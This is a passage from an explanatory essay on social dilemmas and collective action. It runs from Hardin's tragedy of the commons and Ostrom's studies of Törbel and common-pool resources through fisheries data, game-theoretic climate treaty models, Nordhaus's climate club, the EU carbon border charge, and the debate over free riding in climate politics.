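| **8** | 200 | 200 |
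| **9** | 100 | 0 |

A herdsman gains by adding a bull until eight others have done so. If eight herdsmen have two bulls and two have one, nobody gains by changing the size of their herd. The cattle then weigh 3,600 pounds in total, and every herdsman has at most 400 pounds, down from 1,000. The herds therefore stop growing, although Hardin wrote that they would grow "without limit". This is a social dilemma in Kollock's sense, because it has a deficient equilibrium, but not in Dawes's strict sense, because adding a bull is not strictly a dominant strategy.

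### Open access and common property

Hardin's conclusion also depends on premises he did not state. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, lists the assumptions of the conventional theory: anyone may use the resource, and the users do not talk to each other, do not try to change the rules, and care only about short-term profit.

A *common-pool resource*, such as a fishery, a forest or an irrigation system, is hard to stop people from using, and each user leaves less for the others. These physical traits don't determine who has a right to use it. Under *open access*, anyone may take as much as they like. Under *common property*, a defined group owns the resource and can exclude outsiders and limit what its members take. Hardin's pasture is under open access, but many historical commons in Europe were common property. Hardin accepted this point thirty years later, when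 he wrote that his weightiest mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged".

### Cows in Törbel

One of the long-lived commons Ostrom describes in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is in Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied in 1970 and 1971. Its families owned their fields privately but shared the high summer pastures, where outsiders could not send cows. Under a rule from 1517, still in force when Netting was there, villagers could send up only as many cows as they could feed through the winter.

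The rule ties each family's use of the common pasture to the hay it can produce on its own land, so a family can't gain by buying cows for the summer. It is also easy to check. The cows all went up together, and villagers counted them immediately to work out each household's share of the summer's cheese, which depended on how many cows it had sent. An official could fine anyone who exceeded their quota, and he kept half of the fine. This gave him a selfish reason to do a job that would otherwise have posed a volunteer's dilemma. Similarly, in a game-theoretic model of irrigation that Ostrom helped to develop, cheating stays in check only if those who catch cheats gain enough to justify the effort of watching for them.

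Villagers also had to work on the pastures each year. The village's water channels had similar rules. According to Global Geneva's *The Swiss commune that changed ecology*, anyone along a channel could take water in return for a few days' maintenance a year, and rule-breakers faced substantial penalties.

These rules change the game Hardin described. A herdsman who expects a fine no longer gains 800 pounds from an extra bull, and one whose grandchildren will use the same pasture has reason to care about its condition. But the wintering rule favors families with more hay, because they can send more cows. It also limits the herd to what the valley can feed in winter, which may differ from the number the mountain can support in summer.

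### Eight design principles

The rules of long-lived commons differed so much that Ostrom could not recommend any particular ones. She looked instead for features that the systems had in common, and found eight:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. Users' benefits are roughly in proportion to what they contribute, and the limits on use suit local conditions.
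3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and are either users themselves or answerable to them.
5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is, and start low.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, small groups work within larger organisations.

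According to Ostrom, low first penalties can deter cheating because even a small fine shows everybody that someone noticed the offence, and repeat offenders face fines that make cheating unprofitable.

In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies that tested Ostrom's principles and found the principles well supported. They suggested splitting each of three principles in two, for example by separating the monitoring of users from the monitoring of the resource.

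One objection is that Ostrom derived the principles from institutions that had survived. Their shared features may be equally common among groups that failed, and groups that never organised leave few records. Successful systems may also be rare. In *Successfully Governing the Commons*, Trawick (2001) describes a Peruvian village whose fair and transparent water rules gave people a strong incentive to obey, but notes that irrigation systems that work well are unusual anywhere in the world.

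Ostrom did compare surviving institutions with failed ones, and reported that fragile institutions had only some of the principles and failed ones very few. This partly answers the objection, but the principles may still be a result of cooperation rather than its cause, since people who already trust each other will find it easier to appoint monitors and settle disputes.

Wai Fung Lam's study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and others by the government, is more informative because he did not pick only successes. After allowing for differences in terrain and size, Lam found that the farmers' systems were in better repair, delivered more water and produced larger harvests, although many of the government's systems had better engineering. The number of farmers, which ranged up to 475, made no significant difference. But management was not assigned at random, so the government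 may have taken on systems that were harder to manage in ways Lam did not measure.

### A common-pool resource in the laboratory

Experiments can avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which groups may talk or impose fines. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested both in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. In each round, eight players each had 10 or 25 tokens, which they could invest in a safe activity with a fixed return or in a shared resource whose return fell as the group invested more. The group earned most when it put 36 tokens into the resource. In equilibrium each player invests 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group gets 39 per cent of the maximum *net yield*. Net yield is what the resource earns beyond what the same tokens would have earned in the safe activity.

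These figures fit a net yield proportional to *X*(72 − *X*), where *X* is the group's total investment. If players share the yield in proportion to what they invest, someone who invests *x* gets *x*(72 − *X*). Suppose the other seven keep to an agreement and invest a total of 31. A player who invests the remaining 5 gets 5 × 36, or 180. Investing 10 would bring 310, and investing 20 would bring 420. Players with 25 tokens therefore have more to gain from cheating than players with 10. But if the others invest 56, a player does best to invest only 8, so no single choice is dominant, as in the example of the bulls.

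The table gives Ostrom's results for the harder version, with 25 tokens, as percentages of the maximum net yield.

| What players could do | Net yield | After the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither talk nor fine** | 21 | 21 |
| **Talk once** | 55 | 55 |
| **Talk before every round** | 73 | 73 |
| **Fine one another, without talking** | 37 | 9 |
| **Talk once and fine one another** | 85 | 67 |
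| **Talk, then vote to adopt fines** | 93 | 90 |

Players who could not talk did even worse than the theory predicts. When players had 10 tokens each, talking before every round raised the yield from 34 to 99 per cent. As in the experiments that Dawes reviewed, talking helped even though no one enforced the players' agreements.

Talking helped players find the best plan, and it also let them make promises and criticise whoever had broken them, even without knowing who it was. When Robert Moir simply told players in a related experiment which joint strategy would earn the group most, this affected only the next round.

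Fines without discussion left groups worse off than no fines. Players fined each other too much, seemingly in part to retaliate against people they suspected of having fined them. The same warning applies to punishment in public goods games, where fines are also more worthwhile when players can talk. The impressive 90 per cent in the last row covers only groups that chose to have fines. Those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the selection problem also applies here, on a small scale.

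### Fisheries and the cost of organising

Hardin's prediction has been more accurate for ocean fisheries. Ostrom, in *Reflections on the Commons*, gives the example of Georges Bank, a fishing ground off New England, where catches of cod, flounder and haddock had fallen to a quarter of their former level. Everyone knew that overfishing was the cause, but they could not agree on a remedy. The government had passed laws to protect the fish but enforced them erratically, so this was not a case of pure open access.

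The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) assessed 2,665 fish stocks for its 2026 report and classed 37.6 per cent as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The remaining 62.4 per cent were sustainable, down from 64.5 per cent two years earlier, though part of that change comes from new methods and newly included stocks. Larger stocks tend to do better, and 72.6 per cent of the catch came from sustainable stocks. Manuel Barange, who directs the FAO's fisheries division, blames insufficient management more than illegal fishing.

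The regional figures are consistent with that diagnosis. Wyke (2026), in *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*, contrasts the Antarctic, where all 15 monitored stocks are sustainable, with the Mediterranean and Black Sea, where only 58 of 127 are. But regions with weak management also tend to have heavier fishing, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of management.

Ostrom explains why some users organise and others do not by comparing what they expect to gain from new rules with what they must give up. Users have to spend time agreeing on rules, forgo part of their harvest at first, and pay for monitoring for as long as the rules last. A user benefits only if the expected gain exceeds this combined burden, and the rules will come into force only if this is true for enough users to adopt them. The gain is small if the resource is still plentiful or already nearly destroyed.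 It is also small for an industrial fleet that can move elsewhere when the fish run out, while local fishers who depend on the same stock have much more to lose. The burden is lighter when users trust one another, can easily see the state of the resource, and do not have to defend their rules against the government.

Ostrom expected ocean fisheries and other global commons to come closest to Hardin's prediction, because their users have the least opportunity to talk and build trust. Tuna are an exception. They migrate across national borders, yet just over 91 per cent of the assessed stocks are sustainable, which the FAO credits partly to the international bodies that manage them. Tuna are valuable enough to pay for scientific assessments and management. Barange says the same effort would be "financially crippling" for low-value fish such as Senegalese sardinella, even though people may depend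 on them for food.

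## Climate treaties as a dilemma among countries

Migratory tuna, the ozone layer and the climate all cross borders, so one country's restraint benefits others. The economist Scott Barrett puts them in the same class and thinks such problems "in their primitive forms" resemble the prisoner's dilemma (Barrett 1999). The climate is an extreme case because nearly 200 governments share it and none can exclude the others.

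### The free-rider argument

The economist William Nordhaus sets out the usual reasons for expecting too little action. As Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, presents it, the argument comes down to this:

1. A country that cuts its emissions pays for the cuts itself.
2. Every country enjoys the benefit, whether or not it has cut anything.
3. For most of the cuts the world needs, a country's own share of the benefit is smaller than the cost.
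4. No authority can compel a sovereign country to cut emissions or to join a treaty.
5. Governments pursue their own country's interests.

Each country therefore cuts emissions less than would be best for all of them, and gains by leaving the work to others. In one of Nordhaus's examples, an extra ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, of which $4 falls on the United States. An American government that counted only American losses would pay up to $4 to avoid emitting a ton. It would refuse to pay $10, although the other countries would save $21.

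Countries acting alone still make some cuts. In Nordhaus's simplest model, each country charges its polluters the global damage per ton of emissions multiplied by its own share of world output. If there are ten countries of equal size, each charges a tenth of the global damage, and the world makes a tenth of the optimal cuts. If the countries differ in size, the fraction is the sum of their squared shares, which is about 12 per cent for the world's actual economies.

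The problem is worse because people pay for emissions cuts today, while most of the benefit comes later. Nordhaus calls this free riding too, but repeated interaction can't solve it, because future generations can't reward or punish the present one.

Genovese writes in *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* that this reasoning guided climate negotiations from the 1990s until the 2010s. Negotiators concluded that international institutions needed stronger mandates because free riding was so tempting. But a mandate binds a country only as long as the country accepts it.

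### What a treaty can achieve without an enforcer

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines what treaties can do when no third party can enforce them. Because nobody can force a country to join and members can withdraw, a treaty must be *self-enforcing* to last. In the simplest models, this means that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

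Suppose the players in the ten-player example are countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 10, and every cut is worth 3 to each of the ten countries. Some countries sign a treaty, and the members then do whatever is best for them as a group. Outsiders never cut. The table shows the payoffs if the members cut.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
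| **3** | −1 | 9 | 60 |
| **4** | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| **5** | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| **9** | 17 | 27 | 180 |
| **10** | 20 | | 200 |

Three members would lose by cutting emissions, so a treaty has no effect until it has four. A treaty of four is stable. If a member leaves, the remaining three stop cutting, and the departing country's payoff falls from 2 to 0. If an outsider joins, its payoff falls from 12 to 5. A treaty of five is not stable, because the other four keep cutting when a member leaves, and the departing country's payoff rises from 5 to 12. The stable treaty gives the world a total payoff of 80 out of a possible 200.

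The decision to join is now a threshold game, like the one the ten neighbours faced, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does best to join if exactly three others have joined, and to stay out otherwise. Every country would prefer to be one of the six outsiders, so even the small treaty may fail if too many countries wait for others to join.

Treaties also achieve proportionally less when there is more to gain. If each cut is worth 6 to every country instead of 3, two members are enough to make cutting worthwhile, so the stable treaty has only two members and achieves a gain of 100 out of a possible 500. If each cut is worth only 1.5, the stable treaty has seven members and achieves 35 out of 50. With a hundred countries and the original payoffs, four members are still enough, and they achieve 4 per cent of the possible gain. Barrett likewise concluded that treaties can do little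 when many countries share a resource.

Nordhaus gets a similar result when countries choose how much to cut emissions and each further cut costs more than the last. Stable groups then have only two or three members. Ten equal countries would form five pairs, and each pair would charge polluters for the damage done to its two members. This charge is twice what a country would set alone but only a fifth of the global damage.

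### Where the pessimism comes from

A country's incentive to leave a treaty depends on how the remaining members would respond. A treaty could be written to lapse unless all ten countries take part, so that a country that left would see its payoff fall from 20 to 0. But once one has left, the other nine get 17 each if they carry on and nothing if they stop. In the models, they carry on, and every country foresees this. Governments that had staked their reputation on the threat to stop might carry it out.

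Repeated play has the same difficulty. If the countries meet repeatedly, they can threaten to stop cutting emissions for ever after a single defection, as the ten neighbours could. But after a defection they would all gain by agreeing to forget it and start again, so a country that expects such a deal has little to fear from the threat. Barrett's second model is a repeated game that allows only threats that survive such renegotiation, and its conclusion is equally pessimistic.

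In the ten-country example, however, a milder threat is still credible. Suppose that after a country defects, it must cut in the next round while three named countries do not. Seven countries then cut, and the defector gets 11 instead of 20, so it loses 9 after gaining 7. The three countries that do not cut get 21 each, which is 1 more than under full cooperation, so they will refuse to cancel the punishment. If only two countries did not cut, the defector would lose 6, less than it gained; if four did not, they would get 18 each and would rather cancel the punishment. All ten countries can then cooperate in equilibrium if δ, the weight they give the next round, is at least 7/9. If a round lasts five years, that means discounting the future by no more than about 5 per cent a year.

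So a full treaty is possible under repetition, even when countries can renegotiate. But everyone has to be able to see who defected, and the six innocent countries that keep cutting emissions also drop to 11 during the punishment, which parliaments seem unlikely to approve.

Differences between countries can make it easier or harder to cut emissions. If one country produced half of the world's output and nine others shared the rest equally, countries acting alone would make 28 per cent of the cuts that would be best for the group, compared with 10 per cent for ten equal countries, because the largest country would suffer half of the damage from its own emissions. But countries whose economies depend on coal have more to lose from a common policy and less reason to sign.

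Payments could in principle bring such countries in. When a fifth country joins the treaty of four, the original members gain 3 each, or 12 in all, while the newcomer loses 7. The four could pay it 8 and still gain. But each of the four could then leave without ending the treaty and collect 12 as an outsider, so the payments work only if the original members are committed to staying. Nordhaus adds that dividing the money can itself break up a coalition. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the split, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80.

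### A threshold for disaster

The dilemma described so far assumes that each ton of emissions does the same damage as the last. If emissions beyond some point would cause a catastrophe, one country's failure to cut could trigger it, and self-interest might be enough to hold a treaty together. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett writes that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement".

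In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested how people respond to a funding threshold. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reports a later experiment that repeated part of theirs, describes the rules. Six players each started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, it paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and everyone kept what they had not contributed. If it fell short, the players had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the group, of losing whatever they had left.

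| Risk of loss if the fund falls short | Expected money if nobody gives | Money if all give an equal share | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| **50%** | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| **10%** | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, the groups that missed the target made the better financial choice for themselves, and at 50 per cent the two plans were equally good. Missing the target was clearly a failure to cooperate only when the risk was 90 per cent. Half of the groups facing that risk missed it, even though they were in something close to an assurance game.

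Later versions of the game examined who contributes and whether communication helps. Both the 2018 repeat and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* report that when players start with different sums, the poorer ones contribute a disproportionate share. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that letting players express their mood and expectations led to better outcomes, though it did not change the behavior of committed free riders.

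Milinski's players knew exactly how much they needed to collect. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) investigated what happens when players are unsure of that amount. At the University of Magdeburg, 400 students played once in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group 5 cents, representing the benefit of slowing gradual climate change. Unless the group contributed enough chips, every member lost about €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and announced how much they would contribute, but neither was binding.

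The threshold was 150 chips in some groups, while in others a spinning wheel set it between 100 and 200 after everyone had contributed. The researchers also varied whether players knew the exact loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20.

| What players did not know | Average target proposed | Total pledged | Total given | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
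| **Size of the loss** | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| **Threshold** | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| **Both** | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The payoffs explain the collapse. When players know that the group needs 150 chips and it has 149, the last chip costs one of them €1 and saves that player €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. This reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets the 5 cents that every chip earns, while the total benefit to the group is €2. Buying a €1 chip therefore benefits the group but leaves the buyer worse off, so the players again face a social dilemma.

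Uncertainty about the threshold also made people less likely to keep their pledges. When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent gave at least what they had pledged, and one person caused the failure in each of the two groups that failed. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent gave less than they had pledged. Most did not defect completely, however. About a third gave nothing, but slightly more gave exactly ten chips, which used up their cheap ones and cost them €1.

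A little uncertainty does no such harm. With these payoffs, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer if the range of possible thresholds is less than about 16 chips wide, instead of 100. In a follow-up experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg confirmed that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty is below such a dividing line and fails when it is above.

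Climate scientists are unlikely to narrow the uncertainty to within that line soon, since they disagree about which temperature would be dangerous and can't say exactly how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause. The experiment compresses decades of policy into one decision, so it leaves out anything countries might learn as they approach the danger. Even so, it gives good reason not to rely on fear of a tipping point to hold a treaty together, because its players had other advantages. They could communicate, were equally rich, and knew that the disaster was real.

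### Trade penalties and the ozone treaty

When there is no clear natural penalty for failing to cooperate, countries can try to create one through a treaty. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, limited the use of chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and restricted trade with countries that did not join. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that such restrictions turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which every country wants to join if it is sure the others will.

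In the ten-country example, suppose that each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 2 and cost the members nothing. Once four countries have joined, an outsider gets 12 − 8, or 4, and would get 5 by joining. The fifth country therefore joins, and each later one has a stronger reason to, until all ten are in and no country faces a penalty. If each member's restrictions cost an outsider only 1, the treaty stays at four members, because an outsider then gets 8 by staying out. Joining becomes the better choice only when at least eight other countries are members, so a weak penalty can sustain a large treaty but can't make a small one grow.

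The Montreal Protocol is the best example in favor of trade restrictions, since every UN member state has joined it. But the restrictions probably don't deserve all the credit. The treaty also had a fund to help poorer countries with the cost, and manufacturers could develop substitutes for a fairly small set of chemicals, whereas fossil fuels go into making almost everything that countries trade.

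In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate in a climate treaty. He instead proposes splitting the problem into separate but linked agreements, for example on individual gases. Some of these could rely on technical standards that become more attractive as more countries adopt them. Barrett and Dannenberg credit such standards with the success of a treaty that reduced oil releases from tankers.

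### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed the boldest use of trade penalties. Members of his *climate club* would all impose a minimum price on carbon emissions, perhaps $25 a ton, through a tax or by selling permits. They would also charge a small tariff, perhaps 2 per cent, on all imports from non-members. The tariff would be the same however much carbon was emitted in making the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join.

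He tested the idea in a model with 15 regions, using 2011 data. In one example, the carbon price is $25, all the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The table shows the United States' net gain in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on non-members | United States stays out | United States joins |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7.0 | −1.2 |
| **4%** | −8.6 | 35.5 |

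The United States is $8.2 billion better off outside the climate club if there is no tariff on nonmembers, but $44.1 billion better off inside if there is one. Most of that difference comes from the $36.7 billion it gains by taxing imports from countries still outside. This gain shrinks as those countries join, and the club then has to rely on the penalty for leaving to keep its members.

In Nordhaus's model of a climate club, tariffs on non-members usually persuade countries to join. He tested four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent, looking for coalitions that no group of countries would want to leave or join. With no tariff, no country joined at any carbon price, and a coalition that started with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, also collapsed. At $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent was enough for full or nearly full cooperation.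 At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent secured more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, the club achieved little even with high tariffs.

The club fails at $100 because the cost of joining rises much faster than the penalty for staying out. In Nordhaus's simplest model, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, so quadrupling the carbon price makes the cuts sixteen times as expensive, while the damage from a 5 per cent tariff stays the same. The club is therefore weakest when climate change is most harmful and cooperation would be worth most, as with the small treaties in the ten-country example.

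The model also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus wanted to change international trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but the countries facing the tariffs would have to accept that change. If they retaliated, the tariffs would become costly for members, who might prefer to stop imposing them. Nordhaus also warned that tying climate policy to trade could endanger an open trading system that took decades to build. The club also raises a question of fairness. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries, but South Africa, whose economy is unusually carbon-intensive, loses under several versions of the club and joins in fewer than half of them.

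People sometimes use the name "club" for looser groups. Wagner's *The Fossil-Fuel Endgame Doesn’t Require a COP Consensus* likens Nordhaus's club to an April 2026 meeting where 57 countries, with about a third of the world economy, discussed phasing out fossil fuels. Such a group can move faster than UN talks, which need everyone's consent and ended without an agreement in November 2026. But attending a conference does not penalize the countries that stay away, and Nordhaus's model gives no reason to expect that others will follow.

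### Europe's carbon border charge

The closest existing measure to a trade penalty is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. European factories must hold permits for their emissions, which raises their costs and could drive production to countries with laxer rules, a problem known as *carbon leakage*. The EU used to protect its industries by giving them free permits. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) explains that the border charge is replacing these free permits. Importers pay for the carbon that foreign producers emitted in making iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity.

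The charge took full legal effect on 1 January 2026. According to ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets, companies that import at least 50 tons of these goods a year must declare the emissions and hand over certificates the following September. They will not start buying the certificates until February 2027. *Brussels confirms first CBAM certificate price for Q1 2026 at Eur75.36/mtCO2e* (S&P Global, 2026) gives the first quarterly price. At that price, a ton of steel that caused two tons of emissions would carry a charge of about €151 once the free permits have ended.

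Importers can deduct from the EU's border charge any carbon price that the producer has already paid at home. If the exporting country charges its steelmakers €50 a ton, it keeps that money instead of the EU. This gives governments a reason to price carbon, and Moreschi and Medinilla, in *CBAM turns inward*, see the charge's influence in Türkiye, Brazil and China. It is uncertain how much of this the charge caused, since those governments may have had other reasons too.

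The charge changes the game much less than Nordhaus's tariff would. It applies only to certain goods sold to Europe, so a country can avoid most of it by cutting emissions at a few export factories, or by sending Europe the output of its cleanest plants and selling the rest elsewhere. Most emissions come from producing things that are never exported. Nordhaus points out that the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a carbon duty would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. His model and an earlier study of American and European duties both found small effects. The charge can still make it cheaper for Europe to keep cutting emissions while others don't, because European factories lose less business to foreign rivals.

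Foreign manufacturers can currently avoid the EU's carbon border levy by turning steel into simple products before shipping it. EU governments and the European Parliament agreed on 1 December 2026 to close this gap by extending the levy to 417 such goods from 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The deal also allows temporary exemptions if "serious and unforeseen circumstances" would harm the EU's internal market. Both institutions still have to adopt it formally.

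India, South Africa and other developing countries object that Europe is imposing its own carbon price on them without their consent. *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, 2026) notes that many regard this as unfair and as a limit on their industrial development. In *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, Das describes small Indian steel exporters struggling with the cost of measuring and reporting their emissions.

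Moreschi and Medinilla think the latest changes have more to do with protecting European industry than with persuading other countries to cut emissions. That suspicion could weaken the charge as a climate policy, because a government that sees it as ordinary protectionism is more likely to retaliate than to introduce its own carbon price.

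## Whether climate politics is a prisoner's dilemma

The free-rider argument may be the wrong explanation for Europe's border charge if the charge has more to do with protecting European steelmakers than with changing other countries' behaviour. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) argues that, for climate policy in general, the evidence for free riding between countries is weak compared with the influence the idea has had.

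### The challenge

Aklin and Mildenberger derived two predictions from the free-rider argument: governments would make their policies depend on what other governments do, and they would do nothing unless a treaty limited free riding. After reviewing statistics, archives and interviews with political insiders, they concluded that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and with or without such a treaty.

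Aklin and Mildenberger's rival explanation is *distributive conflict*. Climate policy creates winners and losers inside each country, and governments follow whichever side is stronger. If coal companies and mining towns defeat a carbon tax, their country does too little about emissions, just as a free rider would, but the cause is domestic. Aklin and Mildenberger accept that the two explanations often fit the same facts, and argue that free riding is then an unnecessary assumption.

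Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, explain how this conflict changes over time. They distinguish owners of assets that add to climate change, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, from owners of assets that are vulnerable to it, such as coastal property, fisheries and farms in dry areas. Many people own some of each. Cutting emissions lowers the value of the first kind of asset, and failing to cut them lowers the value of the second. Since wealth brings political influence, a policy that reduces one group's wealth also makes that group less able to resist the next policy. The conflict becomes "existential" when owners could lose everything, and they fight much harder than they would over a small loss.

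The theory implies that some governments accused of free riding are instead trying to prevent other countries from cutting emissions. Saudi Arabia has worked to undermine the scientific case for limiting warming to 1.5°C. A free rider would have no reason to do this, because it wants other countries to cut emissions. Suppose that in the ten-country example, where every cut is worth 3 to each country, one country exports oil and loses 5 in sales whenever another country cuts. Each cut elsewhere then leaves the exporter 2 worse off, so it does best if nobody cuts. The exporter, like Dawes's firm that profits from dirty air, is therefore not in a social dilemma in the strict sense.

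The remedy would differ too. A tariff on outsiders is meant to deter free riding, but Colgan and colleagues think governments have given too little attention to compensating the losers at home. They draw a comparison with the abolition of slavery, in which Britain's Parliament paid the slave owners, while in the United States bargaining failed and civil war followed.

The theory is weaker on the owners of vulnerable assets than on the owners of polluting ones. A critic writing for E-International Relations sees little sign that owners of vulnerable assets have much political influence. If they did, the Netherlands should be a leader on climate change, but its record is lukewarm. The owners of polluting assets have certainly been active. Colgan and colleagues report that the five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying.

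### Too little action or none

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied to Aklin and Mildenberger in the journal that had published their article, arguing that standard models of collective action make neither of the two predictions. If they are right, the failure of those predictions is not evidence for or against free riding.

A small change to the ten-country example shows why. Suppose each country can make many cuts, and its first costs 1, its second 2, its third 3 and so on. Every cut is still worth 3 to each country. A selfish government makes three cuts and stops, because a fourth would cost it 4 and return only 3. It does this whether the other nine countries make no cuts or thirty each. But a cut is worth 30 to the ten countries together, so the best plan for the group is thirty cuts each. Without a treaty, every government still makes some cuts, but the group makes only a tenth of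 the cuts it should, as in Nordhaus's simplest model.

The objection is correct about these models, but if free riding is compatible with governments that act alone and ignore one another, examples of such governments can't support the free-riding explanation either. Aklin and Mildenberger answered with *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), and their argument on that narrower point is strong. The world cuts emissions too little, but this is not evidence of free riding, because domestic conflict predicts it as well.

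### What could tell them apart

One test is how a government reacts when other countries do more. The free-rider argument has several versions, and they disagree about this.

| Explanation | What a government does when others cut more |
|---|---|
| **Free riding, if every cut is worth the same** | Makes no change |
| **Free riding, if each further cut is worth less than the last** | Cuts less |
| **Conditional cooperation** | Cuts more |
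| **Learning from others that clean energy pays** | Cuts more |
| **Domestic conflict** | Makes no change, unless the balance of power at home shifts |

The first and last rows are almost the same, so a government that ignores what the others do could fit either account. If a government cut its emissions less when others cut theirs more, that would be good evidence of free riding.

A second test compares countries by size. If governments count only the damage to their own countries, larger countries should charge more for carbon. In 2020, more populous countries did not have higher carbon prices, after controlling for other influences. This is evidence against free riding as the main reason for weak policy, though the test omits the subsidies and regulations that governments also use to cut emissions.

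A third test is whether governments that do little at home encourage others to do more, as free riders would, or try to stop them, as Saudi Arabia has. None of these tests can show that only one explanation is true, because a government could both ignore damage abroad and give in to its coal industry.

### Conditional pledges and public opinion

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target, updates it periodically, and faces no penalty for missing it. More than 120 countries have made part of their pledge conditional on money from abroad or on what other countries do. In a prisoner's dilemma with some means of enforcement, offering to cut emissions if others do is a sensible way to reach cooperation.

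Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested whether such offers win over the public in other countries. They ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in high-emitting countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil. They give the number of countries as ten but list eleven.

In the first experiment, people read about another country's hypothetical pledge, which was either conditional or unconditional, and either more or less ambitious than the cut they had wanted for their own country. Conditional pledges did not make people want larger cuts at home. Unconditional pledges did, but only slightly, and only if they were more ambitious than what the person already wanted.

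In the second experiment, people chose which of two poorer countries should receive money and technology. Adding a conditional pledge to a weak unconditional one usually made a country less attractive, perhaps because the country looked less serious. In the third, people chose between pledges their own government might make. In most countries they preferred unconditional cuts up to the level described as necessary to prevent damaging climate change, and wanted conditions only on cuts beyond that.

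These people were not thinking like players in a prisoner's dilemma, who would want their country to do as little as possible, or like strict conditional cooperators, who would insist on reciprocity from the start. But a voter who supports unconditional cuts in a survey may object when fuel prices rise. The experiments also measured only public opinion, and finance ministries and exporters may care much more about what competitors do.

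Aklin and colleagues review earlier surveys that reached different conclusions about reciprocity. One found that Scandinavians cared about it while North Americans mostly did not. Another found that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States all cared about it, mainly because they wanted the burden to be shared fairly. Pessimism about others may also affect the answers, since people in nearly every country underestimate how many would give something up for the climate.

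Governments give equally mixed accounts of their own decisions. Aldal's *Exploring the problem structure of policy making* examines the five states that submitted stronger pledges in 2022: Australia, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Their speeches at UN summits and press releases at home mentioned both collective action and domestic conflict. Collective action came up more often in the speeches than in the press releases, and the two democracies mentioned domestic conflict more often than the autocracies.

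We would expect this if governments adjust their reasons to their audience, so the statements are weak evidence of why they acted. All five had also strengthened their pledges, and governments that refused might have given different reasons.

### When the United States left

The United States is closer to a natural experiment, because its position on the Paris Agreement has changed with its presidents. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on leaving the agreement, and Joe Biden campaigned in 2020 on renewed climate action. If countries treat each other's efforts as substitutes, other countries should have passed more climate laws after Trump's victory and fewer after Biden's.

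Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, estimated that a country's chance of passing a climate law in a given month fell by 2 percentage points after the 2016 US election, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It rose by 7 points after the 2020 election, a large increase given that countries passed a law in only about 12 per cent of months.

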